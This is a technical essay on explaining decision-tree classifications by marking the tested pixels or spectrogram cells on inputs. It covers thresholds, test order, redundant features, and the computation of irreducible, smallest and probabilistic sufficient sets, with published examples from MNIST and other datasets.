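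An image of a 2 passes through the same four tests as the 7 and differs only in the result of the last one, so it gets the same four marks. Something similar happens in any tree with at least one test, because the deepest leaf always shares its last test with another leaf. Images that end in either leaf have identical marks, whether or not the predictions agree. The marks alone therefore can't determine the prediction. A reader who thinks the marks show why an image is a 7 may just be recognizing the handwritten digit.

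The marked image also leaves out the thresholds. Pixel 25 has a grey level of 20 and a threshold of 30, so a slightly darker smudge in the corner would change the prediction to 2. Pixel 6 could go from 0 to 150 with no effect. Both pixels are marked the same way, so a reader can't tell that pixel 25 is much closer to its threshold.

A subtler loss is that the marked pixels don't show the order of the tests. The order isn't needed to check that the path leads to 7, because the truth of a conjunction doesn't depend on the order of its conditions, but it does affect what each test contributes. The third test checks pixel 6, which has ink in both a 4 and a 0. It excludes only the 0 because the second test has already excluded the 4. If the test on pixel 6 had come first, it would have excluded both.

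The order of the tests also determines how many images share a mark. Every image passes through the root, so the root's pixel is red in every picture from the same tree, whichever digit it shows. If one tree produced all thirty of Bai and colleagues' pictures, they have at least one red pixel in common. Marks from the first few tests are nearly as widespread, and only those from deeper in the tree are specific to a small group of images. A reader would therefore be wrong to treat the early marks as features particular to this 7.

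Finally, the marks don't show which rival digit each test excluded. The bottom right corner is marked because a blank there rules out a 2, and without knowing that, it is hard to see why a blank corner should matter to a 7.

### Drawing more of the path

Most of this information is easy to restore. The drawing below marks pixels that had to have ink in blue (B) and pixels that had to be blank in orange (O), and numbers the marks in the order of the tests. On a real picture, coloured outlines would be better than solid squares because they leave the grey levels visible.

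```
B1  .   B2  .   .
O3  .   .   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   .   .   O4
```

A short key can list the digit that each mark rules out: the first rules out a 1, the second a 4, the third a 0, and the fourth, narrowly, a 2. The 7 and the 2 no longer look alike, because the fourth mark would be blue on the 2.

Real trees are more complicated. An image that fails a test in the MNIST tree usually enters another branch containing several digits, so there may be no single rival to name. One could instead name the digit whose share of the training images falls most at that step. A pixel that the path tests twice may have both a lower and an upper limit, which would need a third colour. A condition such as "at most 200" rules out only the darkest ink, so marking the pixel orange would overstate the condition.

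Two colours still don't show the thresholds. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) includes them by defining a tree's explanation as two lists, one of the lower bounds and one of the upper bounds that the path sets, each with one entry per feature. A feature is part of the explanation if at least one of its bounds is finite. Computing the lists takes time proportional to the number of features plus the depth of the tree.

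For an image, each list of bounds can be drawn as its own picture. In the example, the lower picture has 90 at pixel 1 and 127 at pixel 3, and the upper picture has 150 at pixel 6 and 30 at pixel 25. The pixels with at least one finite bound are exactly the pixels marked for the path, so the red picture shows which pixels have bounds but omits the values.

Forbidden ink is awkward to show because the image has nothing at that spot to point to. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for rules about visual concepts. Its method highlights the patch of the image that matters most for detecting a concept the rule requires. When the rule requires a concept to be absent, the method highlights that concept in a similar reference image that contains it. For path marks, we could put a 2 beside the 7 and mark the ink in the 2's bottom right corner,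 which would probably explain the fourth test better than any colour on the 7 itself.

A series of pictures, one for each node on the path, can also show the order. An ordinary tree would need only one dot in each picture. *Visualizing the decision-making process in deep neural decision forest* (2019) uses a series of heat maps for a tree of depth nine whose nodes take their inputs from a neural network. Each node sends an image left or right with some probability, and the method measures how much that probability would change with each pixel. This gives a heat map for each node on the most probable path. On MNIST and on colour photographs, the digit or object usually affected the routing more than the background did. For some images, the highlighted spots changed a great deal from one node to the next, which a single combined picture would have hidden.

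Each addition makes the drawing more complete but harder to read. A drawing that shows numbers, colours, limits and rivals for a dozen tests is effectively a list of the path's tests placed on the image. Nobody has measured the best balance between completeness and readability for digits. Orange marks may be harder to use than blue ones, because negated statements slowed people down in the experiments on reading trees.

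### Later work and current software

No later publication, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to have marked the path's pixels on an image. Several do something similar but colour something else.

*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) is the closest related work. It trains trees on black-and-white versions of MNIST images, with each tree separating one digit from the other nine. It uses digits partly because their many features are a challenge, and partly because an explanation can be shown as a picture. To explain a prediction, it searches for a set of pixels with a particular logical property, such as being sufficient for the prediction. This set may leave out some of the pixels on the path.

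*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) also trains a decision tree on MNIST, with a sample of 25,000 images. It explains the predictions with SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. The tree's SHAP values were erratic and formed clusters that matched its leaves. Images with the same path got similar explanations, but images of the same digit could get quite different ones if their paths differed.

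*Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* (2019) uses a decision tree to explain a different model. Its method, Tree-LIME, grows a small tree to imitate that model around a single image, and the tree tests patches of the image rather than single pixels. In one reported case, the small tree matched the other model's output exactly, while a linear imitation was off by 0.053. Patches are easier to recognise than pixels, but the path is faithful to the small tree and only approximately faithful to the model that made the prediction.

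Current software for drawing trees concentrates on the tree itself. TensorFlow's *Visualizing and interpreting decision trees* (2023) calls Parr and Grover's dtreeviz the most popular library for drawing decision trees. For a single input, dtreeviz puts dashed boxes around the nodes on the path and draws the branches taken in thick orange. It shows the input's feature values below the leaf and highlights the tested ones. With 20 or more features, it omits the untested ones to save space.

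This works well for a customer with 20 features, but for a digit it produces a row of pixel numbers and grey levels, separated from the image they came from. Parr and Grover include a tree for ten classes of digits, but they draw it as histograms of individual pixels.

The library has since added a view of the path alone and a function that explains a prediction in words. Parr, Lapusan and Grover now also offer a chat in which a language model answers questions about the tree's structure, nodes and training data. Their documentation describes no function for drawing a path on the input image. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) presents another tool, which greys out the part of a feature's range that earlier nodes on the path have excluded. This is useful when a path tests the same feature more than once. Like the library, this tool draws the tree, and its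 example data are penguin measurements.

Adding path marks to such a tool would take little work, since the software already has the path and needs only the width of the image.

### Marks for speech

Marks on a sound naturally go on a *spectrogram*, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other, whose cells each hold the strength of one frequency band at one moment. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) describes spectrograms as the dominant input for neural networks that analyse audio, partly because they let researchers reuse methods developed for images. The marking procedure would work unchanged for a tree that tested single cells.

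Most trees for audio test something else, and whether a mark has a place then depends on how the feature was computed.

| Feature | Place on the spectrogram |
|---|---|
| One frequency band at one moment | A single cell |
| Average of one band over the whole recording | A full row, with no position in time |
| Cepstral coefficient at one moment | A full column, with no single frequency |
| Cepstral coefficient summarised over the recording | None |

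In *Machine Learning in Acoustics*, McCarthy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained decision trees on 30,000 recordings of 60 people saying the digits in English. They computed the average and standard deviation of each of 513 frequency bands over the recording, which gives 1,026 features. The bands are about 21.5 hertz apart, so a test on band 100 would become a horizontal line on the image near 2,150 hertz. The line would show which frequencies mattered but not when in the word they mattered. A test on the band's standard deviation would produce the same line as a test on its average, although the first measures how much the band's loudness varies and the second measures how loud it is.

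The tree classified 75 percent of the test recordings correctly, and 87 percent when it used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) instead. To compute MFCCs, software groups the frequencies into bands that match human hearing, then combines the bands into a few numbers that describe the overall shape of the spectrum. Each coefficient depends on all the bands, so it doesn't correspond to any one frequency. In this experiment, at least, the features that made the tree more accurate also made its path harder to mark on the image.

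A single path can mix features that can be marked on the image with features that can't. *Symbolic Audio Classification via Modal Decision Tree Learning* (Marzano, Pagliarini and colleagues, 2025) trains decision trees to recognise age, gender and emotion from speech, and lung diseases from recordings of breathing. One of its rules for pneumonia has two conditions on the band at 919 hertz and a third on the irregularity of an MFCC. On a spectrogram, the first two would share one line and the third would have no mark.

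Their simplest rule shows why it matters which side of the threshold a value falls on. To separate healthy people from those with bronchiectasis, a disease that widens the airways, it tests only how much the second MFCC varies, with a threshold of 2.46. Values below the threshold mean "sick" in the list of rules, but the prose says that values above it do. At least one of these versions is wrong, and a mark in one colour would look the same for both.

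Marzano and colleagues also tested *modal* decision trees, which can place a condition in time. Such a tree can test whether the recording contains an interval in which the band at 353 hertz never gets louder than a given level. An explanation could mark that interval as a short segment of a row. The segments would be coarse, because the researchers reduced every recording to five points in time. On ten tasks, the modal trees' accuracy came within two percentage points of that of ordinary trees.

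The features on a path can't be marked this way for ISOLET, because the order of its features is unknown. More than half of them are spectral coefficients, which might otherwise have been placed on a spectrogram. Cole and Fanty (1994), in *ISOLET (Isolated Letter Speech Recognition)*, also note that every feature has been rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so even if someone recovered the order, a threshold would not correspond directly to any physical loudness or frequency.

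Researchers do mark spectrograms to explain neural networks' predictions. *Explaining Spectrograms in Machine Learning* (2024) highlights the regions that affect how networks identify vowels or distinguish voiced from unvoiced sounds. These highlights are estimates of importance made after the prediction, whereas path marks can be read directly from the tree. One advantage of the estimates is that they have been checked against a known answer. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (2024) includes a simple case in which the sound to detect was a burst of noise with a known beginning and end, and the highlighted region matched the burst. A tree grown on spectrogram cells could be checked the same way, but there seems to be no published example of one with its path marked.

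## Removing marked pixels the prediction does not need

Marking every pixel on a path often marks some that the prediction does not need. A tree has to sort every kind of input, so a test can matter for some of the inputs that pass through it but not others.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give an example with only three leaves. The tree predicts from the weather whether people will play tennis. If the humidity is normal, it predicts a game. If the humidity is high, it tests the outlook, and predicts a game on overcast days but not on rainy or sunny ones. A humid, overcast day takes the path

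$$(\text{humidity}=\text{high})\wedge(\text{outlook}=\text{overcast})\rightarrow\text{game}.$$

The outlook alone determines this prediction, because an overcast day with normal humidity also leads to a game. The humidity test matters only on rainy and sunny days.

For the humid, overcast day, the outlook alone is an *irreducible sufficient set*, a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any feature. (Researchers also call this a "sufficient reason" or an "abductive explanation".) Humidity is a *redundant feature* because the path tests it but this set leaves it out.

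A marked pixel can be redundant only if at least two leaves predict the same class. If every leaf predicted a different class, changing the result of any test on the path would lead to a different leaf and so change the prediction. This is why all four marks on the 5-by-5 image of a 7 are necessary. Bai and colleagues' MNIST tree has about 298 leaves per digit, so there are many ways for a marked pixel to be redundant.

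### One pixel out of ten

Better training would not always remove the problem. Izza and colleagues prove that for some tasks every correct tree has a path with far more tests than the prediction needs. Their example is the rule "at least one of $m$ features is on":

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_m)=x_1\vee x_2\vee\dots\vee x_m .$$

Suppose a decision tree predicts whether an image of ten pixels, each inked or blank, contains any ink. If the first pixel it tests is inked, the answer is certain, so that branch ends in a leaf that predicts "ink". If the pixel is blank, the tree has to check the other nine in the same way. This repeats until one pixel is left, whose two branches end in "ink" and "blank". The same reasoning applies to any order of the pixels, so every correct tree has this shape, provided it never tests the same pixel twice on a path.

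If the tree tests the pixels in numerical order, its paths look like this:

| First inked pixel | Tests on the path | Pixels needed | Redundant pixels | Share of possible images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/8 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1/1,024 |
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1/1,024 |

An image with ink only at pixel 10 gets ten marks, although pixel 10 alone is enough for the prediction. With $m$ features, the longest path is $m$ times as long as it needs to be. A blank image goes through the same ten tests and gets the same marks, but its prediction needs all ten, because ink anywhere would change the prediction.

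Nine of the eleven paths in the table contain redundant tests. But if all 1,024 images are equally common, half of them stop at the first test, and the average image has only about one redundant mark. If most pixels in real images are blank, as in MNIST, more images reach the long paths.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Izza and colleagues remove redundant features with a short algorithm:

1. Free every feature that the path does not test, which means letting it take any value.
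2. Choose a feature on the path that has not had its turn, and free it too.
3. Search the tree from the root. At a node that tests a free feature, follow both branches. At a node that tests a held feature, follow only the branches that are compatible with the path's condition on it.
4. If the search reaches a leaf of another class, hold the feature again for good. Otherwise leave it free.
5. Return to step 2 until every feature on the path has had its turn.

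The features still held fixed at the end form an irreducible sufficient set. Each feature needs to be tested only once, because freeing more features can only add possible routes through the tree. If freeing a feature let the tree reach another class early on, it would still do so later.

On the longest "ink" path of the ten-pixel tree, freeing pixel 1 makes reachable a leaf that also predicts "ink", so the pixel stays free. The same happens with pixels 2 to 9. Freeing pixel 10 makes the leaf that predicts "blank" reachable, so that pixel stays marked.

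The last pixel on a path always stays marked if the other outcome of its test is a leaf of another class. Marking the full path makes the root's pixel red in every picture, but the removal step can unmark it in pictures where it made no difference to the prediction.

Each search visits a node at most once, so the running time for one path is $O(|T|\times|F|)$, where $|T|$ is the number of nodes and $|F|$ the number of features. Checking a path of 12 pixels in Bai and colleagues' tree of 5,957 nodes would take at most about 71,000 node visits. Izza and colleagues' program took about a twentieth of a second per input on a laptop for a tree of similar size grown on the LETTER data.

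Grey levels complicate step 3. The algorithm holds a pixel to the path's condition, such as "at most 200", instead of its actual grey level. Izza and colleagues prefer this because the result then applies to every input on the path, and they state that both versions leave the same features. That is true when each feature has only two values, but it can fail when a tree tests one pixel at several thresholds. Consider a tree with two pixels, A and B:

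- If A is at most 127, the tree predicts 7 when B is at most 200, and 2 otherwise.
- If A is above 127, the tree predicts 7 when B is at most 100, and 2 otherwise.

An image with pixel A at 0 and pixel B at 20 is classified as a 7. If we only require B to be at most 200, B could be 150, and raising A to 255 would change the prediction to 2, so A has to stay marked. If we hold B at its actual value of 20, the prediction is 7 whatever A is, so we can remove A's mark. To explain a single image, it makes sense to hold the actual values, because any set of pixels that suffices under the path's conditions also suffices under those values, and sometimes a smaller set is enough.

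### The order decides which marks survive

The algorithm doesn't specify which feature to try first, and the choice can change the result. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, use a tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids by four yes-or-no features:

- $x_1$: the flowers are fragrant
- $x_2$: the plant has one or two leaves
- $x_3$: the flowers are large
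- $x_4$: the plant is sympodial, so each new shoot grows from the base of an older one

A plant with all four features takes a path that tests all four, and the tree predicts Cattleya. This path contains two irreducible sufficient sets, $\{x_1,x_4\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3,x_4\}$. The removal algorithm finds one or the other, depending on where it starts:

| Turn | Held when starting with $x_1$ | Result | Held when starting with $x_2$ | Result |
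|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_2,x_3,x_4$ | drop $x_1$ | $x_1,x_3,x_4$ | drop $x_2$ |
| 2 | $x_3,x_4$ | keep $x_2$ | $x_3,x_4$ | keep $x_1$ |
| 3 | $x_2,x_4$ | keep $x_3$ | $x_1,x_4$ | drop $x_3$ |
| 4 | $x_2,x_3$ | keep $x_4$ | $x_1$ | keep $x_4$ |

If we try removing $x_1$ first, we can drop it, but the other three features are then all necessary. Starting with $x_2$ leaves only two features. Of the 24 possible orders, the 8 that try $x_1$ before both $x_2$ and $x_3$ leave three features, and the other 16 leave two. Only $x_4$ is kept in every order.

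Two programs could therefore run this algorithm correctly on the same tree and image and still mark different pixels. Digits allow far more variation than orchids do, since Audemard and colleagues counted over 482 billion irreducible sufficient sets for one MNIST image, though most of them probably use pixels outside the image's path. Marking the full path always gives the same marks for the same tree and image.

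Being able to choose the order in which pixels are removed can be useful. Negated statements slowed people down in the experiments on reading trees, so software could try the blank pixels first and remove as many as possible, leaving the marks mostly on the ink. But someone could also try different orders until the marks happen to look like the outline of the digit. The picture would then be more plausible but no more faithful, so a picture with marks removed should come with a note of the order used.

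After removal, the picture also no longer shows every pixel the tree tested to make the prediction, and someone looking for a fault in the tree may want to see them all. Izza and colleagues are concerned with a different reader, such as a physician whom unnecessary conditions might distract from the symptoms that matter. Recent work doesn't always make this distinction. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) proposes two lists of bounds that still contain the redundant features.

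### How much redundancy real trees have

Izza and colleagues (2020) used two programs to grow decision trees on 80 public datasets, then checked the trees' paths for redundant features. Interpretable AI searches for an accurate tree within a depth limit, which they set to six. ITI grows a tree greedily and then prunes it. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9 percent of those in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant feature.

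These averages combine trees that differ widely. The table shows the average share of redundant features for six of the ITI trees, counting only paths that had any.

| Dataset | Classes | Paths | Paths with redundancy | Redundant share of those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECT (heart scans) | 2 | 8 | 87% | 65% |
| SPAMBASE (emails) | 2 | 72 | 76% | 25% |
| ADULT (census records) | 2 | 255 | 75% | 22% |
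| German credit | 2 | 50 | 46% | 22% |
| PENDIGITS (pen positions of handwritten digits) | 10 | 469 | 25% | 11% |
| LETTER (printed letters) | 26 | 2,429 | 6% | 9% |

Trees with many classes tend to have less redundancy, although there are exceptions. A feature is redundant only if every leaf that becomes reachable when its value varies has the same class as the original leaf, which happens easily with two classes but rarely with 26. An MNIST tree that separates all ten digits may therefore resemble the PENDIGITS tree more than the ADULT tree. If so, removal would clear only one or two marks from a path of a dozen. This is a guess from other datasets, and pixels could behave differently from pen positions.

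Small trees have the problem too. In their later paper, Izza and colleagues examined published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that search for the tree that best balances accuracy against the number of leaves. People often recommend these "optimal sparse" trees because they are easy to interpret.

| Dataset | Program | Paths | Paths with redundancy | Largest redundant share of a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
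| monk1 | OSDT | 7 | 4 (57%) | 33% |
| tic-tac-toe | OSDT | 8 | 6 (75%) | 60% |
| compas | OSDT | 5 | 3 (60%) | 33% |
| monk2 | GOSDT | 9 | 5 (55%) | 40% |

The percentages are high, but they come from only 29 paths. The 60 percent figure comes from a path that tests five features when two are enough. Izza and colleagues verify this by trying all eight combinations of the other three features, and the prediction is the same every time. On monk1, a third program, BinOCT, had redundancy on a smaller share of its paths (28 percent), but more of the features on those paths were redundant (two thirds).

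Izza and colleagues list 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, including one from the 1984 book that introduced the widely used CART algorithm. Every tree has redundancy in some of its paths, with the share ranging from 11 to 80 percent. In a medical tree with 20 paths, the share is 65 percent.

For larger datasets that need deep trees, they give a few individual paths:

| Dataset | Tests on the path | Features in an irreducible sufficient set |
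|---|---|---|
| ADULT | 16 | 5 |
| ann-thyroid | 40 | 5–6 |
| coil2000 | 10 | 2–4 |
| fars | 48 | 9 |
| kddcup | 27 | 12–13 |

Izza and colleagues report that in some cases there were over seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones. Only the ann-thyroid path comes close to this ratio, with 35 redundant tests if five features suffice, but the comparison is misleading because it counts tests rather than features. The path lengths must include repeated tests of the same feature, since the ADULT path has 16 tests and the dataset has only 12 features in these experiments. The standard version of the thyroid data has 21 features, so if five are necessary, a path can have at most 16 redundant features, or about three times as many. The lower ratio is the relevant one for path marks, because a pixel gets a single mark however often the path tests it.

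### Finding the smallest set

The orchid example suggests looking for a *smallest sufficient set*, one with the fewest features possible. One way to find the smallest set on a path is to try removing its features in every order, but the number of orders grows too fast with the number of features for this to be practical.

We can also compare the path with every path that leads to another class. For each of those, we list the features on which the two paths disagree. A set of features is sufficient if it includes at least one feature from every list, because each of those other paths then conflicts with a feature whose value we hold fixed. For the orchid, the lists that matter are $\{x_4\}$, $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_1,x_3\}$. Every sufficient set must contain $x_4$ and either $x_1$ or both $x_2$ and $x_3$.

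It is easy to start with all the features and drop them one by one as long as every list is still covered, but finding the fewest features that cover every list is a classic hard problem. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier proof that finding a smallest sufficient set for a decision tree is NP-hard. This means no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all trees unless P = NP, which computer scientists generally assume is false.

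A computer can check every subset of a short path's pixels in moments, since a path of 12 pixels has only 4,096 subsets. The number of subsets becomes a problem for long paths, or when the search covers all 784 pixels instead of just those on the path.

Arenas and colleagues search all the pixels with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. One variable per pixel records whether to hold it, and one per node records whether an image could reach it. The conditions require that the root is reachable, that reachability passes down the tree correctly, that no leaf of the other class is reachable, and that at most $k$ pixels are held. They double $k$ until a solution exists and then narrow $k$ down.

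They tested this on MNIST images, with every pixel turned black or white, using trees that only decide whether an image shows a 1. Each set size in the table is an average over ten images.

| Leaves in the tree | Accuracy | Smallest set, images of a 1 | Smallest set, other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.8% | 17.0 pixels | 3.6 pixels |
| 200 | 99.1% | 19.0 pixels | 4.3 pixels |
| 300 | 99.3% | 31.2 pixels | 4.4 pixels |
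| 400 | 99.3% | 32.1 pixels | 5.2 pixels |
| 500 | 99.3% | 43.6 pixels | 5.8 pixels |

The searches took less than three seconds on average, so the theoretical difficulty did not get in the way at this size.

The two kinds of image differ for much the same reason as in the ten-pixel example. A little ink in the wrong place can rule out a 1, just as one inked pixel proves that an image isn't blank. To guarantee a 1, the set must exclude every leaf that predicts another digit. Larger trees have more of those leaves, and the sets for 1s grow with them even after accuracy levels off.

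The pixels on a path are always sufficient, so the smallest sufficient set can't contain more pixels than the path does. In the tree with 500 leaves, the paths of the ten 1s must therefore test at least 43.6 different pixels on average, whereas a perfectly balanced tree of that size would have paths of about nine tests. Even after removing as many pixels as possible, more than forty would remain marked on a typical 1, far too many for a simple explanation.

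### Digit images in two colours

Arenas and colleagues also draw smallest sufficient sets on the digits. One of their trees has 1,486 leaves and decides whether an image is a 3. In the pictures, white marks the light pixels in the set, grey marks the digit's other light pixels, and red marks the dark pixels in the set. A caption gives the number of pixels in each set. They draw similar pictures for a tree that recognizes the digit 1, with 591 leaves, and one that recognizes the digit 9, with 1,652.

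MNIST digits are light on a dark background, so white marks show where there must be ink and red marks show where there must be none. Bai and colleagues use red for both, which hides this difference. Because every pixel is either black or white, the two colours give the complete condition without thresholds. Any image with ink at the pixels marked white and none at those marked red gets the same prediction from the tree.

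The tree misclassifies two of the 3s in the pictures. The marks on those images show which pixels are enough to make the tree reject a 3, which could help someone investigate the mistake.

The search behind these pictures considers every pixel, not just those marked on the image's path, so the resulting set may contain pixels that the path never tests. The set explains why the prediction must hold, but it may not describe the tests that the tree carried out on that image.

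### Sets that are probably sufficient

If a guarantee needs forty pixels, we might accept a smaller set that nearly always works. Arenas and colleagues study sets that determine the prediction with probability at least $\delta$. Suppose we hold the features in a set $S$ at their values in the input $x$ and choose the other $u$ features at random, with each equally likely to be on or off. The set is *$\delta$-sufficient* if

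$$\frac{\text{number of completions } z \text{ with } \kappa(z)=\kappa(x)}{2^{u}}\ \ge\ \delta .$$

At $\delta=1$, a $\delta$-sufficient set is an ordinary sufficient set. Lower values can give odd results. In the ten-pixel example, 1,023 of the 1,024 images contain ink, so for any image with ink the empty set is $\delta$-sufficient even at $\delta=0.999$, and the explanation has no marks. The blank image needs all ten pixels marked even at $\delta=0.9$, because freeing a single pixel reduces the probability to one half.

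Removing features one at a time no longer works either. Arenas and colleagues give a tree with three features and an input where all three are on. The tree predicts 1 unless exactly one feature is off:

| Features held | Probability of the same prediction |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Any two | 1/2 |
| Any one | 1/2 |
| None | 5/8 |

At $\delta=5/8$, the algorithm would try removing each feature in turn and keep all three, because removing any one of them lowers the probability too far, even though the empty set qualifies. This can't happen with ordinary sufficient sets, because any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient.

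Arenas and colleagues prove that finding a smallest $\delta$-sufficient set is NP-hard for every fixed $\delta$ above 0 and up to 1. If $\delta$ is part of the input, even finding a $\delta$-sufficient set that contains no smaller one is hard, although this is easy at $\delta=1$. They also show that the task becomes tractable if each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, or if switching a feature on can never change the prediction from 1 to 0. Neither condition is likely to hold for digits. Bai and colleagues' MNIST tree has 2,978 testing nodes and only 784 pixels to test, so many pixels must appear in several branches. Switching a pixel on can also count for or against a digit.

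The computation is also demanding in practice. Arenas and colleagues used 5-by-5 images of rectangles for this experiment because the logical conditions become much larger. The table gives averages over three tall rectangles for a tree with 50 leaves.

| $\delta$ | Pixels in the smallest set | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 s |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.2 s |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 26.6 s |
| 0.95 | 7.7 | 33.1 s |
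| 1 | 8.3 | 0.04 s |

Accepting a 5 percent chance of a different prediction shortened the explanation by less than one pixel and took about 750 times as long. Removing more pixels required accepting a chance of error that would make the explanation much less useful.

### Images that never occur

Sufficiency covers every possible image of 784 black-or-white pixels. There are $2^{784}$ of these, or about $10^{236}$, and nearly all of them look like random static rather than digits. A pixel may stay marked only because some image of static could reach another class if that pixel were free to change. Someone who wants to know why the tree classified a handwritten 7 as a 7 could reasonably object that such images are irrelevant.

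The objection applies less to the removed pixels than to the marks that remain. A set that is sufficient for all possible images is also sufficient for all real ones, so every pixel the algorithm drops is unnecessary for real digits too. Some of the remaining marks may also be unnecessary for any digit a person would write, so the redundancy figures above may be too low, but not too high.

Another argument for the strict definition is that nobody knows exactly which images a tree will receive. Scans have smudges and cameras fail, and a guarantee that covers every possible image doesn't depend on a guess about which images are normal. Izza and colleagues have high-risk and safety-critical uses in mind, where it is reasonable to want such a guarantee. The argument is weaker for a reader who only wants to understand one ordinary prediction.

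Arenas and colleagues present probability as a way to relax a definition that may be too rigid in practice. Their version doesn't answer this objection, because it sets each free pixel by an independent coin toss. Almost all the resulting images look like static, so the probability measures how the tree behaves on static. Arenas and colleagues leave more realistic distributions, in which neighbouring pixels can depend on each other, to future work.

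A more direct reply is to exclude impossible inputs. Izza and colleagues show how to rewrite the removal problem as a set of "if these, then that" rules, known as Horn clauses. Further rules of the same form can describe which inputs are possible, and removal still takes polynomial time. For credit data, a rule might be that a customer aged 20 can't have held a job for 25 years. For digits, it might be that if pixels 405 and 407 both have ink, so does pixel 406 between them.

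This works well when someone can write down what makes an input impossible. A rule about gaps in a stroke would exclude a lot of static, but many patterns that satisfy it would still look nothing like writing. No short list of rules describes every shape that people write as a 7.

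## Comparing the marks with other pixels that explain the same prediction

Removing redundant features from a path leaves only features that the path tests. Other features can also be enough for the tree to make the same prediction.

The orchid tree gives a small example. Consider a plant with none of the four features: it isn't fragrant, doesn't have one or two leaves, doesn't have large flowers and isn't sympodial. The tree tests fragrance ($x_1$) and then the number of leaves ($x_2$), and predicts that the plant is not a Cattleya. Neither test is redundant. PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons*, a page in the manual of a Python library for explaining trees, works through a tree of the same shape and lists three irreducible sufficient sets for such an input:

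$$\{x_1,x_2\},\qquad \{x_1,x_3\},\qquad \{x_4\}.$$

Only $\{x_1,x_2\}$ lies on the path. The tree predicts Cattleya only for sympodial plants, so knowing that this plant isn't sympodial is enough to rule out that prediction, even though the computer never ran that test. Marking the path would highlight $x_1$ and $x_2$ but leave out the one feature that is sufficient by itself.

Izza and colleagues distinguish "path explanations", which use only features on the path, from explanations that can use any feature of the input. An irreducible sufficient set of path features is still irreducible when we consider all the features, so searching beyond the path can add such sets but can't rule any out.

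The added sets can be shorter or longer than the path. Bounia (2024), in *Enhancing the Intelligibility of Boolean Decision Trees with Concise and Reliable Probabilistic Explanations*, reports average sizes for trees grown on standard datasets:

| Dataset | Path | Irreducible sufficient set | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 11.1 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Fetal health | 12.2 | 17.3 | 10.8 |
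| Colic | 8.0 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Glass | 6.9 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

In three of the four rows, the irreducible sets have more features on average than the paths. Removing features from a path can't make it longer, so these sets must include features that aren't on the path. Someone who starts with the whole image instead of the path may end up with more marks, even though none of them is redundant.

Finding a smallest set remains NP-complete even when the search is restricted to the path, as Bounia (2025) proves in *Using Submodular Optimization to Approximate Minimum-Size Abductive Path Explanations for Tree-Based Models*.

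### Millions of sets for one digit

Audemard and colleagues counted the sets on two subsets of MNIST, one with only 3s and 8s and the other with only 4s and 9s. For each pair of digits, they trained ten trees with scikit-learn's default settings, each on nine tenths of the images. They then explained each tree's predictions for up to 100 of the remaining images.

| | 3 against 8 | 4 against 9 |
|---|---|---|
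| Accuracy | 96.07% | 95.47% |
| Nodes in the tree | 507 | 540 |
| Size of an irreducible set, median (maximum) | 19 (28) | 22 (30) |
| Size of a smallest set, median (maximum) | 19 (28) | 22 (30) |
| Number of irreducible sets, median | 14,849,376 | 7,392,384 |
| Number of irreducible sets, maximum | 16,922,386,736,640 | 715,892,613,696,000 |

A typical image has millions of irreducible sufficient sets, and only some of them come from the path. For the image with 482,185,073,664 sets, Audemard and colleagues draw two, with blue dots for pixels that are on and red dots for pixels that are off. The two sets differ at many pixels, but both correctly explain the same prediction by the same tree.

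Many sets of pixels can tie for smallest, so asking for the smallest set doesn't determine which one to show. For 3s and 8s, the median image has 32 smallest sets, and one image has 3,072. For 4s and 9s, the program stopped at its limit of 10,000 smallest sets on 16 of 1,000 images.

The sizes in the table are surprisingly large, since a perfectly balanced tree with 507 nodes would have paths of about eight tests. Audemard and colleagues obtained the irreducible sets by removing features from the path, so these sets can't be larger than the path, and neither can a smallest set. At least half of the paths must therefore have 19 or more tests for 3s and 8s, and 22 or more for 4s and 9s, so the trees must be very lopsided.

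Bounia used the same software on the same pairs of digits and reports average paths of 17.9 tests for 3s and 8s and 15.6 for 4s and 9s. The first average fits easily with a median of at least 19. The second is possible only if the shorter half of the paths average about nine tests or fewer. The trees and images were different, and the two papers may count repeated tests of a pixel differently, but the gap remains unexplained. Both sets of figures suggest that real paths are about twice as long as a balanced tree would need, so the actual average for Bai and colleagues' ten-digit tree is probably well above the lower limit of 11.5 tests.

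Each "feature" in these counts is a yes-or-no condition on a pixel, such as "pixel 406 is above 127", which the software creates from a test in the tree. A tree with 507 nodes has 253 tests, and the trees for 3s and 8s used 251 different conditions on average, so nearly every test counted as a separate feature. If a set contains two conditions on the same pixel, they count as two features but produce only one mark.

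Conditions on the same pixel also depend on each other. If a pixel has a grey level of 150, it can't drop below 90 without also dropping below 127. Audemard and colleagues' definitions treat the conditions as if they could vary independently, so an explanation has to hold for some combinations that can't occur in any image. There could be far fewer visibly different sets of pixels than sets of conditions.

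### Pixels in every set and pixels in some

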